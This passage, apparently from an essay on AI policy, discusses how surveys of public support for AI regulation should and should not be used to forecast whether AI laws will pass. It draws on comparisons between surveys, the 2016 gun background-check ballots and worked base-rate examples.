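A second survey helps even if it has the same weaknesses. Lundgren and Tallberg used the same panel company as the Melbourne team, Dynata, and asked a very similar question, whether AI "requires regulation". India had the lowest support of the seven countries in both surveys, which makes that result more convincing. China was among the most supportive countries in their survey but below the international average in the Melbourne one, a conflict that someone with only one of the surveys would miss. Because the surveys were a year apart and their questions gave different examples of AI, nobody can say which is closer to Chinese opinion.

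A single survey cannot show whether opinion lasts, and if it never mentions trade-offs, no adjustment to the answers can reveal which ones people would accept. It also cannot represent the views of people outside the panel. In a country where many people have never heard of AI, it is better to report that the survey did not measure a national mandate than to estimate one. A government in that position would benefit most from paying for a few extra questions: one that reverses the survey's statement for half the sample, one that offers a choice between two real proposals, and one that asks people to rank national problems.

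### How far opinion predicts law

Even a well-tested mandate is only moderate evidence that a law will pass. In November 2016, Maine voters rejected a measure requiring background checks on most private gun sales, by about 52% to 48%. On the same day, Nevada voters passed a similar measure by less than one percentage point. National polls at the time usually found more than 80% of Americans in favour of such checks, more than 30 points above the vote in either state.

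The polls may have measured support for the principle of background checks accurately, but voters were deciding on a legal text after a campaign. Opponents in Maine argued that the measure would make it an offence to lend a rifle to a friend without a check, and people who like the idea of background checks could vote against that. Voters were also not a cross-section of adults, and gun owners in a rural state had strong reasons to turn out.

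AI regulation also combines a popular principle with a complicated text and well-funded opponents who will look for the part of the text that people dislike. So 70% or 80% support for the principle should not make anyone confident that a particular measure would win a vote. Two ballots on guns are too few to estimate how much support usually falls, and the drop surely depends on the issue and the campaign.

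Ballot measures on AI itself would be a better guide, and recording the polls and their exact wording beforehand would make it possible to compare them with the result. Elections for office are harder to use. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterm elections, but a candidate who opposed one may have won for other reasons.

Legislatures put more steps between opinion and law than ballots do. Someone has to draft a bill, find time for it, and get it past committees, lobbyists and sometimes a president. Current AI policy shows how far the result can be from what the public wants. Lundgren and Tallberg compared what people in their seven countries wanted with what the major powers were doing. The European Union's approach, which emphasises safety and public authority, came closest to public preferences. The American approach, which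 emphasises innovation and leadership by companies, was the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans.

Public opinion is an especially poor guide to timing. If roughly the same majority wanted more regulation in 2024 and in 2026, that majority cannot explain why a law would pass in one year and not the other. A forecaster estimating whether a country will adopt an AI law by a certain date should look first at how often similar bills become law, how far the current bill has got and who has to vote for it. The forecaster can then use polls to adjust the estimate.

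How much a poll should change a forecast of whether a bill will pass depends on how unusual the poll result is. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 bills of a certain kind pass within two years, and that polls show 70% support for the general idea behind 8 of the 10 that pass and 54 of the 90 that fail, because most regulation sounds sensible to people answering a poll. A bill with such a poll result then has an 8 in 62, or 13%, chance of passing, three points higher than without the poll.

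Now suppose that majorities in both parties support a bill's actual terms after hearing what it would cost, and that this is true of 4 of the 10 bills that pass but only 9 of the 90 that fail. A bill with that kind of support has a 4 in 13 chance of passing, or 31%. The second poll is more valuable because failed bills seldom have one like it, even though it may well show a lower percentage in favor.

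### Which figures to use in a forecast

Of the figures available now, those from questions that made people choose deserve the most weight, because respondents had to give something up to express a preference. Lundgren and Tallberg find that people choose safety over innovation by a moderate margin, which is less striking than 70% or 86%. Their finding suggests that a government proposing strict safety rules would start with the public somewhat on its side, but that a campaign about lost jobs or lost innovation could change that.

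Support within the party whose votes a bill needs is also useful evidence, so for an American bill the share of Republicans who say the government has done too little (53%) is more informative than the national total. A forecaster should track that share using the same pollster's identically worded question, and worry if it falls while the Democratic share rises.

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where views on regulation have responded strongly to prominent events. An accident that the public blamed on AI could make the issue a higher priority within days, and the existing majority for caution would then matter much more than in a year without such an event. It makes sense to forecast the chance of such an event separately rather than look for it in the polls.

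The figure for trust in India provides almost no evidence of a public mandate, because it would probably be about as high for any subject on which the government is popular. The same goes for the majorities that endorsed every possible regulator. The Melbourne ranking of countries by demand for regulation is a poor guide to which will legislate first. Its order depends partly on who joined the panels, and in the European Union a single act covers countries whose publics gave quite different answers.

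These forecasts should give no weight to self-rated understanding of AI. In the Melbourne survey, Indians rated their knowledge of AI higher than people in any other country did (3.5 on a five-step scale) and were the least likely to want regulation, while Finns rated theirs among the lowest (2.2) and were the most likely to want it. This doesn't show that demand for regulation will fade as people come to understand AI. Tests of knowledge in seven countries show a slight tendency in the opposite direction, and the Indian and Finnish averages differ for the reasons that make self-ratings hard to compare across countries.
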